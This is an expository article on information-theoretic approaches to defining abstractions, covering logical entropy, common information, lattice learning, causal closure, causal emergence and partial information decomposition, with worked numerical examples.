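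The logarithm follows from the conditions, although it appears in none of them. One can merge nm equally likely outcomes into one in two stages, first within m groups of n and then across the groups, so the loss for nm is the loss for n plus the loss for m. Given continuity, only multiples of the logarithm have this property.

The result covers only deterministic processing. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) extends it to processes that add noise, for which the loss becomes the conditional entropy of the input given the output. The first condition then no longer holds in general. If one stage replaces a coin toss with a fresh toss and the next discards the result, each stage loses 1 bit, but the whole process loses 1 bit rather than 2.

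### Counting distinctions

A great deal depends on weighting losses by λ. Baez and colleagues show that weighting them by a power of λ instead leads to a different family of entropies, the Tsallis entropies. With λ² the result is

h(A) = 1 − Σ p(block)².

This is the probability that two independent draws land in different blocks. The statistician Corrado Gini published the formula in 1912. Alan Turing used the probability of a repeat, 1 − h, in codebreaking, and ecologists use h as an index of species diversity. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, calls it logical entropy because it counts the pairs of outcomes that a partition distinguishes.

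For Ann and Ben, h is 2/3 each. Of the 36 ordered pairs of faces, 20 are told apart by both Ann and Ben, so their mutual logical information is 20/36 = 5/9. The meet separates only 16 pairs, so its h is 4/9. With Shannon entropy, common and mutual information are equal here, at 0.918 bits.

Logical entropy also treats the overlaps between variables as intersections of sets. Each variable corresponds to the set of pairs of outcomes it distinguishes, and h is the probability of that set, so no overlap can be negative. Shannon entropy does allow negative overlaps, as the earlier example of two fair coins and their xor shows. Any two of these variables are independent and together determine the third. In a Venn diagram of their Shannon entropies, the region where all three overlap must have an area of −1 bit for the areas to add up correctly. With logical entropy, the same region has an area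 of zero, because no pair of outcomes differs in all three variables.

A drawback of logical entropy is that independent variables share logical information. The partitions for two fair coins both separate HH from TT and HT from TH, so their mutual logical information is 1/4. Ellerman proves that any two partitions that each have more than one block share at least one distinction. This makes sense for a count of distinctions, but it means that we can't test for independence by checking whether mutual logical information is zero.

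Logical entropy also saturates near 1 when a partition tells apart many equally likely outcomes. It is 0.999 for a thousand outcomes and 0.999999 for a million, while the Shannon entropies are about 10 and 20 bits. Shannon entropy measures how many yes-or-no questions the distinctions require. With eight equally likely outcomes, three questions make all 56 ordered distinctions. The first makes 32, the second adds 16 and the third adds 8, but each adds 1 bit of Shannon entropy because it halves the number of possibilities. Ellerman converts logical entropy to Shannon entropy by replacing 1 − p with log₂(1/p) inside the averages.

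Using h in Shannon's formula gives the distance h(A|B) + h(B|A), the probability that exactly one of the two partitions separates a random pair. It is 2/9 for Ann and Ben. Statisticians call this distance the Mirkin metric, and Meilă characterises it by squaring the weights in the fourth axiom and changing log K to 1 − 1/K in the fifth. A drawback of squaring the weights is that two clusterings 0.2 apart on each of two equally large data sets are only 0.1 apart on the combined data. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) traces such differences to the number of elements drawn at random. Information measures describe one element and its two labels, while pair-counting measures describe two elements drawn together.

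### Atoms of entropy

Down and Mediano (2024), in *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy*, keep Shannon's values but explain where the negative overlap comes from. Their atoms are the sets of two or more outcomes. A pair's value is the entropy lost by merging its two outcomes. A triple's value is the entropy lost by merging all three, minus the values of the three pairs inside it, and so on for larger sets. A variable contains every atom whose outcomes don't all lie in one block of the variable's partition. The values of those atoms add up to the variable's entropy, and the values of the atoms that two variables share add up to their mutual information.

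Two fair coins give eleven atoms. The last three columns below give the number of atoms of each size that the first coin contains, that both coins contain, and that both coins and their xor contain.

| Atom | Number | Value of each (bits) | First coin | Both coins | Both coins and xor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 6 | 0.500 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Triple | 4 | −0.311 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
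| Total value (bits) | | | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Ellerman's count shows that the two coins share distinctions. The two shared pairs contribute 1 bit, but the larger atoms cancel it. All three variables together share no pairs, so only the larger atoms remain, which add up to −1 bit. Down and Mediano prove that an atom with an even number of outcomes never has a negative value and one with an odd number never has a positive value, whatever the probabilities.

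Sets of atoms can also represent information that no partition can. *Algebraic Representations of Entropy and Fixed-Sign Information Quantities* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes and the partitions 1|23 and 2|13. The only pair that both partitions separate is 1 and 2. No partition separates only that pair, because 3 would have to share a block with both 1 and 2. But the atoms {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} form a set, and their values add up to the mutual information. Common information is the value of the largest set of shared atoms that belongs to a partition, which is why it can fall far short of mutual information.

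Down and Mediano's main demonstration uses two systems devised by James and Crutchfield, each with three variables of two bits. In the first, every pair of variables shares a different bit. In the second, all three variables share one bit, and their other bits are two coin tosses and the xor of those tosses. Every entropy, joint entropy and mutual information is the same in both systems, but a suitable sum of atoms differs. The drawback is the number of atoms, which is 2ⁿ − n − 1 for n outcomes. A die has 57 atoms, and twenty outcomes give more than a million.

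In the partition lattice, the meet of all three variables distinguishes these two systems more easily. It has one block in the first system and contains 1 bit in the second. This only works if the copies of the shared bit are perfect.

### A 1% error removes all the common information

Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy that is wrong with probability ε. If ε is zero, X and Y have the same partition, and both their common information and their mutual information are 1 bit. If ε is 1%, the four combinations have these probabilities:

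| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| X = 1 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

As with the faulty sensor, the rare errors leave the meet with one block, so the common information is zero even though the mutual information is 0.919 bits.

The drop is larger with more values. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* considers a variable with N equally likely values and a copy that occasionally slips to the next value, with the last slipping to the first. The common information falls from log N to zero as soon as the probability of a slip is positive. The paper describes this sensitivity as perhaps "the biggest flaw" in Shannon's lattice theory. The join, however, changes continuously, as do entropy and mutual information. If X and Y each move by a small Shannon distance, their join moves by at most the sum of the two distances.

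Suppose Alice sees a million independent copies of X, Bob sees the corresponding copies of Y, and each computes something from their own string. Gács and Körner asked how many bits per symbol they can extract and still agree on, allowing a chance of error that shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. The answer is the entropy of the meet, so with a 1% error rate between X and Y it is still zero. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) gives a recent derivation, and *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* concludes that highly correlated variables may have nothing explicitly in common. At that 1% error rate, if Alice and Bob each compute one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, their bits disagree at least 1% of the time, however long the strings are. Longer strings don't help because Alice and Bob can't add redundancy to them, as a sender can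 to a message on a noisy line.

If two people, or two networks, classify a million photographs identically except for a few mistakes, the meet of their partitions may still have only one block. This is a serious problem for defining shared abstraction as the meet.

### Repairing common information

The most direct repair is to allow a tolerance. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes a version in which the shared variable U need not be an exact function of Y, as long as H(U|Y) is at most some tolerance δ. Wentworth and Lorell relax their conditions on shared variables in a similar way. For the noisy bit, the only informative function of X is X itself, and H(X|Y) is 0.081 bits. If U has to be a function of X, the common information is 0 when δ is below 0.081 and 1 bit when it is above, so it still jumps, and its value now depends on the choice of δ.

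The shared partition is also no longer unique, since starting from Y would give Y's partition instead of X's. One cannot sort partitions into classes of "nearly the same" either, because small differences accumulate. If each copy in a chain differs from the one before by 1%, neighbours are 0.162 bits apart, but the tenth copy is 0.88 bits from the original.

A second approach is to find a variable that accounts for the whole dependence between X and Y. James and Crutchfield's functional common information, which Down and Mediano also discuss, is the smallest entropy of any function of the pair (X, Y) that makes X and Y independent once its value is known. Such a function corresponds to a partition, so this approach stays inside the lattice. For the noisy bit, the functional common information is 1 bit, and either X or Y achieves the minimum. But it is still 1 bit when the copy is wrong 49.9%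 of the time and drops to zero at 50%, when X and Y become independent, so the discontinuity is now at 50% error instead of at 0%.

Aaron Wyner's common information removes the jump in this example by allowing variables outside the lattice. It is the minimum of I(X, Y; W) over all variables W that make X and Y independent given W, including variables that involve extra randomness. For the noisy bit, the best W is a hidden fair bit from which X and Y are both copied, each with an error rate of about 0.5%, which gives 0.990 bits.

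| Measure (bits) | 0% errors | 1% | 49.9% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.919 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Functional common information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wyner's common information | 1 | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0 |

*Common Information Dimension* (2023) explains that Gács and Körner's version of common information measures the bits that two people can each extract from what they observe, whereas Wyner's measures the shared randomness they would need to produce X and Y separately. Wyner's version is never less than the mutual information. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), both versions equal the mutual information when X and Y are independent given the meet, as with Ann and Ben, and otherwise neither does.

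In Wyner's version, the hidden bit W no longer corresponds to a partition of the original four outcomes. When X and Y disagree, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nobody can work it out from the data. Representing W as a partition would require adding outcomes that record it. This is a major drawback for a definition of abstraction, because neither observer can still compute the shared concept exactly from what they see.

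Other versions loosen Wyner's requirement. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* describes a function that runs from Wyner's quantity to Gács and Körner's as its parameter varies. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) uses a relaxed form in which X and Y may keep up to γ bits of mutual information once W is known. This relaxed quantity changes continuously with γ and stays the same under one-to-one relabelling of X or Y, as re-encoding invariance requires. But it is hard to calculate, and as of 2020 no formula for it was known even for a fair bit and its noisy copy. For continuous variables, *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (2021) derives a bound by comparing them with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances.

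## Choosing which partitions count as abstractions

There are 15 ways to partition the faces of a fair die into three pairs. Each has the same entropy as Ann's partition, 1.585 bits, and nothing in the lattice makes any of them a better abstraction than the others. So a definition of abstraction needs a rule from outside the lattice for selecting partitions.

Researchers have tried several. Information lattice learning looks for partitions that come from simple features or symmetries and summarise a data set well. Predictive rules keep a partition if finer detail doesn't help anyone forecast its blocks. Causal emergence keeps a partition if causes and effects are more tightly linked at that level than at any finer one. (Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents rely instead on redundancy across the parts of a system.)

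### Features, symmetries and simplicity

*Information Lattice Learning* (Yu, Evans and Varshney, 2023) extends the earlier work on partitions from symmetries. The paper's program first builds a list of candidate partitions without using any data, then searches the list for a few that together explain a given data set.

The program builds candidate partitions from a short list of seeds, which are either features or symmetries. The features include picking out one coordinate, sorting the coordinates, subtracting one from another, and dividing by a whole number from 2 to 19 and keeping the quotient or the remainder. The symmetries are shifts, rotations and reflections. Yu and colleagues chose these seeds to resemble the elementary arithmetic and geometry that some psychologists think babies are born with. The program combines the seeds into more complicated features and groups of symmetries.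 Each feature defines a partition, as do the orbits of each group. The program then adds joins and meets of these partitions, usually stopping early because a partition built from many alternating joins and meets is hard to explain. It tags each partition with its origin.

One example of the search uses a biased die whose faces 1 to 6 have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding up the probabilities in each block of a partition *projects* this distribution onto the partition. Yu and colleagues call the result a rule.

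| Partition | Rule | Entropy (bits) | Gap from a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.200 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.571 | 0.133 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up the absolute differences between the rule and what a fair die would give.

*Lifting* does the reverse, turning rules into a distribution over the faces. Many distributions usually fit the same rules, so the program chooses the most even one, which has the smallest sum of squared probabilities. With a single rule, the program splits each block's probability equally among its members. Lifting the rule for Ann's partition gives 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15.

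The aim is to find a set of rules R that solves

minimise Δ(lift(R), data), with H(r) ≤ ε for every rule r in R,

where Δ measures the mismatch and ε caps the entropy of each rule. No partition in the set may be finer than another, because the rule for the finer one would determine the rule for the coarser one. Without the cap, the finest partition would always win, since its rule is simply the data.

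The search is greedy. Suppose the cap is 1 bit, which excludes Ann's partition. With no rules yet, lifting gives a fair die, and the largest gap is for odd versus even, so the program adds that rule. The next lift gives each odd face 0.2 and each even face 0.133. This puts too little probability on faces 1 to 4, so the program adds the rule for {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}. Lifting both rules gives 0.208 for faces 1 and 3, 0.142 for 2 and 4, 0.183 for 5 and 0.117 for 6. Faces 1 and 3 get equal probability because the join of the two partitions is 13|24|5|6, although their true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The program then raises the cap in steps and reports the whole sequence of rules.

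### What the search recovered

Yu and colleagues applied the method to 370 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach. For the soprano and bass voices, the first rule was that the soprano sings above the bass. Later rules captured the usual range of each voice, the preference for notes of the scale, and the preference for consonant intervals. The rule about scales uses the partition that groups notes an octave, or 12 piano keys, apart. The program had reached this partition in two ways, as the remainder on division by 12 and as the orbits of a shift by 12 keys.

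The rules for four voices and sequences of chords were compared with the 75 topics of an undergraduate music theory course. Seven topics need information that the data left out, such as accents. The rules covered 45 of the other 68, or 66%. Of the 23 they missed, 18 concern longer-range structure, such as key areas and musical forms, and five fell outside the lattice. Most of the 18 students who attempted a class assignment on 25 of the rules could explain most of them in musical terms.

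The program's recovery of 66% of music theory depended partly on the seeds it was given. Some topics, such as intervals, are little more than a seed (here, subtraction). But the seeds include every divisor from 2 to 19, and the search selected 12 when run on music. When Yu and colleagues used the same lattice and settings on compounds formed by pairs of the first twenty elements, it selected 8. The remainders when atomic numbers are divided by 8 roughly match the main groups of the periodic table, and the rules included common pairings such as group I with group VII. The match holds only at this end of the table, where the rows are short, and even here the remainders group hydrogen with the halogens.

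A candidate partition can group points that aren't close together. In another example, two people play two pianos at once. One always plays a higher key than the other, who uses only black keys. On a plot of their notes, people readily see six groups: the region above the diagonal and five columns. Yu and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the raw data and on data transformed by several methods for reducing dimensions. No cluster had an overlap of 0.5 or more with any of the six groups (the number of points in both divided by the number in either), while information lattice learning recovered all six exactly.

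They also report 90% accuracy in reading handwritten digits after ten examples of each, and nearly 75% after one. This is weaker evidence about selecting partitions, because the classifier compares images by how much one must be smoothly deformed to match the other.

### How much the seeds decide

Information lattice learning keeps very few partitions, mostly because the seeds generate few candidates. In a demonstration on a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 7, Yu and colleagues used only 21 candidate partitions, and the search kept three of them under a cap of 2 bits. Noise has little effect because a rule records probabilities, which an occasional exception changes only slightly.

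The seeds also reintroduce a dependence on coordinates. Renumbering the piano keys at random would not change the entropy of a given partition or the reconstruction error. But remainders and differences of the new numbers would produce different candidates, almost certainly without the octave partition. Lifting has a related problem, because the most even distribution depends on how finely the outcomes are listed. If the list separates a 6 on the left side of the table from a 6 on the right, a 6 becomes two outcomes and gets twice the default probability. Yu and colleagues compare choosing a lattice to choosing a language, which shapes what one can say, and suggest trying several.

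In *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, Yu and Varshney (2026) connect the method to graphical models, which build a complicated joint distribution out of simpler pieces. They point out that a rule is the probability distribution of the variable recording which block an outcome falls in. If lifting maximises Shannon entropy instead of minimising the sum of squares, the lifted distribution is a product with one factor for each selected partition. For the biased die, this makes "odd" and "at most 4" independent, so faces 1 and 3 together get a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with the true figure of 0.4.

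Structure learning usually means deciding which given variables to connect, but here the search chooses the variables themselves. A line in the partition lattice shows only that one partition is coarser than another. It doesn't show statistical dependence between variables, so the lattice is not the resulting graphical model. Yu and Varshney add that the rules summarise observations and can't be used to predict the effects of interventions without further assumptions.

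They also write the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise:

L(R) = D(p‖lift(R)) + α|R| + β Σ H(r) + γ Ω(R).

The terms penalise reconstruction error, the number of rules, their entropy and the complexity of describing their partitions. The weights α, β and γ are free choices. The complexity Ω depends on the description language, so choosing that language is another form of choosing the seeds.

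### Prediction

A rule based on prediction can choose a partition without a list of simple features. For a system that produces a sequence of observations, the rule groups two pasts together if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. The resulting blocks are called *causal states*. If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, every past implies the same probabilities, so there is only one causal state, even though each toss carries 1 bit of information. If heads and tails alternate, there are two causal states, one for pasts that end in heads and one for pasts that end in tails.

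Causal states form the coarsest partition of the pasts that keeps all the information about the future. Merging any two of them would group pasts with different forecasts. Relabelling the observations one to one doesn't change the causal states, so the definition is invariant under re-encoding. But it gives only one partition, and finding coarser abstractions requires predicting less than the full future.

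A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain in this example has four states, and each row of its transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state for one current state.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

No two rows are equal, so the causal states are just the four states. Now suppose we only want to predict the next block of a partition. Adding up columns gives these probabilities for 12|34 and 13|24:

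| From | Into {1, 2} | Into {3, 4} | Into {1, 3} | Into {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For 12|34, states in the same block give the same forecast, so we can replace the original chain with a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9. A partition with this property is *lumpable*. The partition 13|24 is not lumpable, because the chance of staying in {1, 3} is 0.7 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 3. A two-state chain would need a single probability of staying in {1, 3}, but that probability depends on how likely each of the two states is.

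Of the 15 partitions of these four states, only three are lumpable: 12|34, the finest partition and the one-block partition. So the rule is selective here, and it depends only on the probabilities. (Mathematicians call this version strong lumpability. Weak lumpability requires the smaller chain to work only for certain starting probabilities.)

The rule is also fragile. If we move 0.01 of probability in the first row from state 2 to state 3, 12|34 is no longer lumpable. We could allow partitions for which knowing the exact state would improve the forecast only slightly, but even a modest tolerance would then admit 13|24, for which the improvement is only 0.009 bits per step in the long run.

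### Three kinds of closure

A computer running the command c = a + b sets c according to a and b, whatever the electrons in its transistors are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use this independence from lower-level detail to define emergent levels in natural systems. They define three ways in which a coarse process Z, computed from a more detailed process X, can be self-contained.

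*Informational closure* means that X's past doesn't help predict Z's future once Z's past is known. In symbols, I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

*Causal closure* compares two partitions of the past. One groups the pasts of X by what they imply about Z's future, and the other groups the pasts of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of blocks correspond one to one, so that every distinction that matters for Z's future is visible in Z. Despite its name, causal closure tells us about interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

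*Computational closure* means that Z's causal states are a coarsening of X's causal states. We can then get the best model of Z by simplifying the best model of X, without starting again from data.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the current state of X, both also imply computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as they show with another four-state chain. From state 1 or 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks of 12|34 looks like tosses of a fair coin. Such a sequence has only one causal state, and a single state is a coarsening of any set of states, so the level is computationally closed. But the exact current state determines the next block with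 certainty. Requiring only computational closure would therefore allow a level that discards all the information useful for predicting it.

Informational closure can also accept far too many partitions, because it allows an observer to use Z's whole past. For example, suppose a clock hand steps through 13 positions in a fixed order. Any partition of the positions with more than one block produces a record that repeats every 13 steps. Someone who has watched the record long enough knows where the hand is, so being told its position adds nothing. All 27,644,437 partitions are therefore informationally closed, but only the finest partition and the one-block partition are lumpable.

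Rosas and colleagues reduce this excess by treating levels as equivalent if they have the same *ε-machine*, which consists of a process's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. In the clock example, every partition except the one-block partition has 13 causal states that follow one another in a circle, so the 27 million levels reduce to two classes. A part of the system that varies at random, independently of everything else, is also informationally closed, but it counts as trivial under this equivalence because it has only one causal state.

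### The lattice of closed levels

Rosas and colleagues describe the closed levels as a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions. Strictly, they need not form one, because the join of two closed levels may not be closed. Suppose two lamps switch on or off at random at each step. A hidden bit determines whether they will match, and a coin toss then resets the bit. Nothing helps predict either lamp alone, so each is a closed level. But the hidden bit predicts whether the lamps will match, so the two lamps together are not closed.

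Unlike the join, the meet of two lumpable partitions is always lumpable. Each block of the meet is a union of blocks of the first partition and also a union of blocks of the second. Two states that share a block in either partition therefore have the same chance of entering any given block of the meet. Any two states in the same block of the meet are connected by a chain of such pairs, so they have the same chance too. So the lumpable partitions form a lattice, but its joins can be finer than those of the partition lattice. In the lamp example, the coarsest lumpable partition that includes both lamps also includes the hidden bit.

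One of their case studies is the Ehrenfest model of a gas, in which n molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities depend only on z, so partitioning the arrangements by z is lumpable. With 40 molecules, this partition reduces about 1.1 trillion arrangements to 41 counts, which can be simulated exactly without tracking individual molecules.

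This works because the molecules are interchangeable in the model, and states with the same counts form an orbit under exchanging molecules. More generally, if a symmetry leaves a system's transition probabilities unchanged, its orbits form a lumpable partition. This suggests using the symmetries of the dynamics, which is less arbitrary than drawing up a list of seeds.

Rosas and colleagues also find a closed level in a simple neural network. In a Hopfield network, a model of memory, each neuron's chance of switching on depends on a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, and the weights come from stored patterns. The sum depends only on how closely the current activity resembles each pattern, so the current resemblances are enough to predict future ones. This result relies on knowing the formula for the weights. For large systems known only from data, estimating the ε-machines is difficult,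 which they name as the main practical limitation.

### Causal strength

A level can be closed without being interesting. Suppose a system has four states and always stays in the one it starts in. All 15 partitions of those states are lumpable, but the coarser ones add nothing to what the finest shows about how the system works. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) objects that closure identifies valid summaries but doesn't measure what a coarser level adds.

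Hoel's alternative is to score the links between causes and effects. Set a system with n states to each state in turn, with equal probability. Call this state the cause C and the next state the effect E. Then

determinism = 1 − H(E|C)/log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(E)/log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if each cause has one certain effect and 0 if every effect is equally likely whatever the cause. Degeneracy is 1 if all causes lead to the same single effect and 0 if the effects are evenly spread. The score is determinism minus degeneracy, which simplifies to

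score = I(C;E)/log₂ n.

Scoring a partition means treating its blocks as the states of a smaller chain, averaging the rows and summing the columns within each block. In the four-state chain above, the finest partition scores 0.358, 12|34 scores 0.531 and 13|24 scores 0.120. The information falls from 0.716 bits for the finest partition to 0.531 for 12|34, but the score rises because the most that the effect could reveal about the cause falls proportionally more, from 2 bits to 1. A high score therefore means that the information is a large fraction of this maximum, even if a finer partition gives more information in total.

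Hoel followed the score along a single path from the finest partition to a coarser one. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the comparison to the whole lattice. They define a partition's gain as its score minus the highest score among finer partitions, and keep the partitions whose gain is positive.

Jansma and Hoel's six-state example has a score of 0.63 at the finest level. One partition into three pairs raises it to 0.84, while another partition into three blocks lowers it to 0.13. A five-state example has a source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Only 5 of its 52 partitions have a positive gain, and the partition into source, cycle and sinks has the largest gain. They also designed seven-state systems in which only one of the 877 partitions stands out.

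The rule doesn't require the smaller chain to be accurate. In the four-state chain, it keeps the finest partition and 12|34, which has a gain of 0.172. It also keeps 1|2|34, which scores 0.359 and so beats the finest partition by about 0.001. This partition isn't lumpable because states 3 and 4 have different chances of moving to state 1. Hoel's original method would discard it. That method starts a random walker in every state, follows it for five steps and rejects any partition whose smaller chain gives different probabilities. Jansma and Hoel dropped the check, saying it made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

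### Uniform interventions and the cost of searching

The score depends on giving every state of a level the same probability, so the experiment differs from level to level. For the partition 1|234, giving the two blocks equal probability puts the system in state 1 half the time, whereas giving the four states equal probability puts it there a quarter of the time. Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected to its reliance on equal probabilities.

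Jansma and Hoel defend the choice with the example of a light switch. To find out what the switch does, we compare up with down, without weighting each position by the number of ways to arrange its atoms. They liken this to a randomised trial at each level. They also point out that coarser levels can show gains under other assumptions, even when states are weighted by how often they occur.

That supports the claim that gains exist, but the choice of interventions still affects their size. If we give the four states of the chain equal probability and carry those probabilities up to each coarser level, the gain of 1|2|34 rises from 0.001 to 0.020. With a cut-off of 0.01, whether this partition counts as an abstraction would depend on that choice. Like lifting, the score also depends on how finely someone lists the states.

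Computing a gain exactly requires the score of every finer partition. Jansma and Hoel did this for systems with up to eight states, and so up to 4,140 partitions. For networks of 40 states, which have about 10³⁵ partitions, they used a greedy search that repeatedly merges the two blocks that give the best score when combined. Following one path from the finest partition to a single block requires scoring 10,660 partitions. They followed several paths and compared each partition only with the finer ones they had sampled. This can overstate a gain, because the sample may miss a finer partition with a higher score.

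### Where the rules disagree

Consider a system of two coins in which each step turns over one coin at random. This is the Ehrenfest model with two molecules and q = 1. The table compares five of the 15 partitions of the system's four states.

| Partition | Lumpable? | Score | Gain over finer partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins | Yes | 0.500 | Nothing finer |
| Number of heads | Yes | 0.579 | 0.079 |
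| Whether the coins differ | Yes | 1 | 0.421 |
| First coin | Yes | 0 | None |
| {HH, HT}, {TH}, {TT} | No | 0.210 | None |

Seven partitions are lumpable, including the first coin. At each step that coin has an even chance of being turned over, so its future is a series of fair tosses, and knowing the second coin doesn't help predict it. The first coin fails the causal strength test for the same reason, since setting it to heads doesn't affect how it will lie one step later.

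The partition with the highest score records whether the coins differ. This alternates at every step, so cause and effect correspond perfectly. Comparing ε-machines leads to the same partition, because HH and TT imply the same future, as do HT and TH. Even the full description of both coins therefore has only two causal states.

Different symmetries of the same system can give different partitions. Exchanging the two coins leaves the transition probabilities unchanged and gives the partition by number of heads. Turning both coins over also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but gives the partition by whether the coins differ. A researcher who allowed only exchanges would never consider this second partition, which causal strength ranks highest.

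The result of information lattice learning depends on what counts as the data. If the data are single arrangements, the four arrangements are equally common in the long run. Lifting no rules already gives this distribution, so the search returns no partitions. If the data are pairs of successive arrangements, 8 of the 16 possible pairs occur, each with probability 1/8. The rule "exactly one coin changed" has zero entropy, and lifting it reproduces the data perfectly. The search could find this rule if the seeds can express it. But the rule partitions pairs of arrangements, and no partition of the four arrangements is equivalent to it.

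## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

In a clear photograph of a dog, the head, the paws or the coat alone can show that the animal is a dog. If the dog is behind a sofa, perhaps only a protruding tail shows it. If someone cuts the photograph into tiny squares, no single square shows a dog, although all the squares together do. The concept is the same in all three cases, but the information about it is distributed differently across the parts of the image.

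This matters for theories that identify abstractions by repeated information, such as Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. A reader commenting on *natural latents the concepts*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that no single atom of a dog encodes "this is a dog", since an atom in the same state could belong to a cat or an elephant. Only much larger pieces of the animal, or its DNA, carry that information redundantly.

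Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that several variables, called sources, provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, and measures each part. The sources might be pieces of a photograph, and the target the species of the animal in it. Information is redundant if every source provides it on its own, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it takes several sources together. For example, an encrypted letter and its key provide only synergistic information about the message.

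### Two sources

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the scheme. Call the sources X₁ and X₂ and the target T. Write R for the redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique information in each source, and S for the synergy. Then

I(X₁;T) = R + U₁,

I(X₂;T) = R + U₂,

I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Ordinary information theory supplies the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Once R is chosen, the other three unknowns follow by subtraction. Raising R by 0.1 bits lowers each source's unique information by 0.1 bits and raises the synergy by 0.1 bits.

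The mutual informations therefore fix only the difference R − S. This difference is the central overlap in a Venn diagram of the three variables' entropies, so the overlap is −1 bit for two coins and their xor, which have 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy. Williams and Beer show that the overlap is even less useful with three sources. It is +1 bit if all three sources are copies of the target, a fair bit. It is also +1 bit if the sources are three coins and the target records whether the number of heads is odd, although any two of the coins together give no information about the target.

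If no part can be negative, the redundant part R can't exceed the information that either source gives about the target, and it must be at least I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T) − I(X₁,X₂;T). In the table, COPY means both sources are copies of the target. For XOR and AND, the sources are two fair coins. The target records whether they differ for XOR, and whether both landed heads for AND.

| Gate | From X₁ (bits) | From X₂ | From both | Possible R |
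|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 |

Most measures give the same results for COPY and XOR because non-negativity allows only one split in each case. For AND, it allows R to be anything from zero to all the information that one coin provides.

### Two answers for AND

Williams and Beer define redundancy one target value at a time. For each value t, they work out how much a source reduces the surprise at t on average:

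I(T = t; X) = Σ p(x|t) [log₂ 1/p(t) − log₂ 1/p(t|x)].

They take the smallest of these reductions among the sources, then average over the target's values:

R = Σ p(t) minᵢ I(T = t; Xᵢ).

Suppose the AND is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The first coin must have landed heads, and seeing it raises the probability of a 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. The surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, a reduction of 1 bit. If the AND is 0, the initial surprise is only 0.415 bits. Two times in three the first coin is tails, which removes all the surprise. Otherwise it is heads, and the surprise rises to 1 bit. The average remaining surprise is 0.333 bits, so the reduction is 0.082 bits. The second coin gives the same reductions, so

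R = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits.

Neither coin then has any unique information, and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

A measure based on common information instead sets R to the mutual information between the target and the meet of the sources. The meet of two independent coins has one block, so R is zero. Each coin then has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.189 bits.

There are reasons for both answers. When both coins land tails, either one alone is enough to show that the AND is 0, which sounds like redundancy. But the coins are independent, so any quantity that can be computed from each coin separately must be constant. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, discuss redundancy like this between independent sources as "mechanistic", meaning that it comes from how the target depends on the sources rather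 than from a correlation between them.

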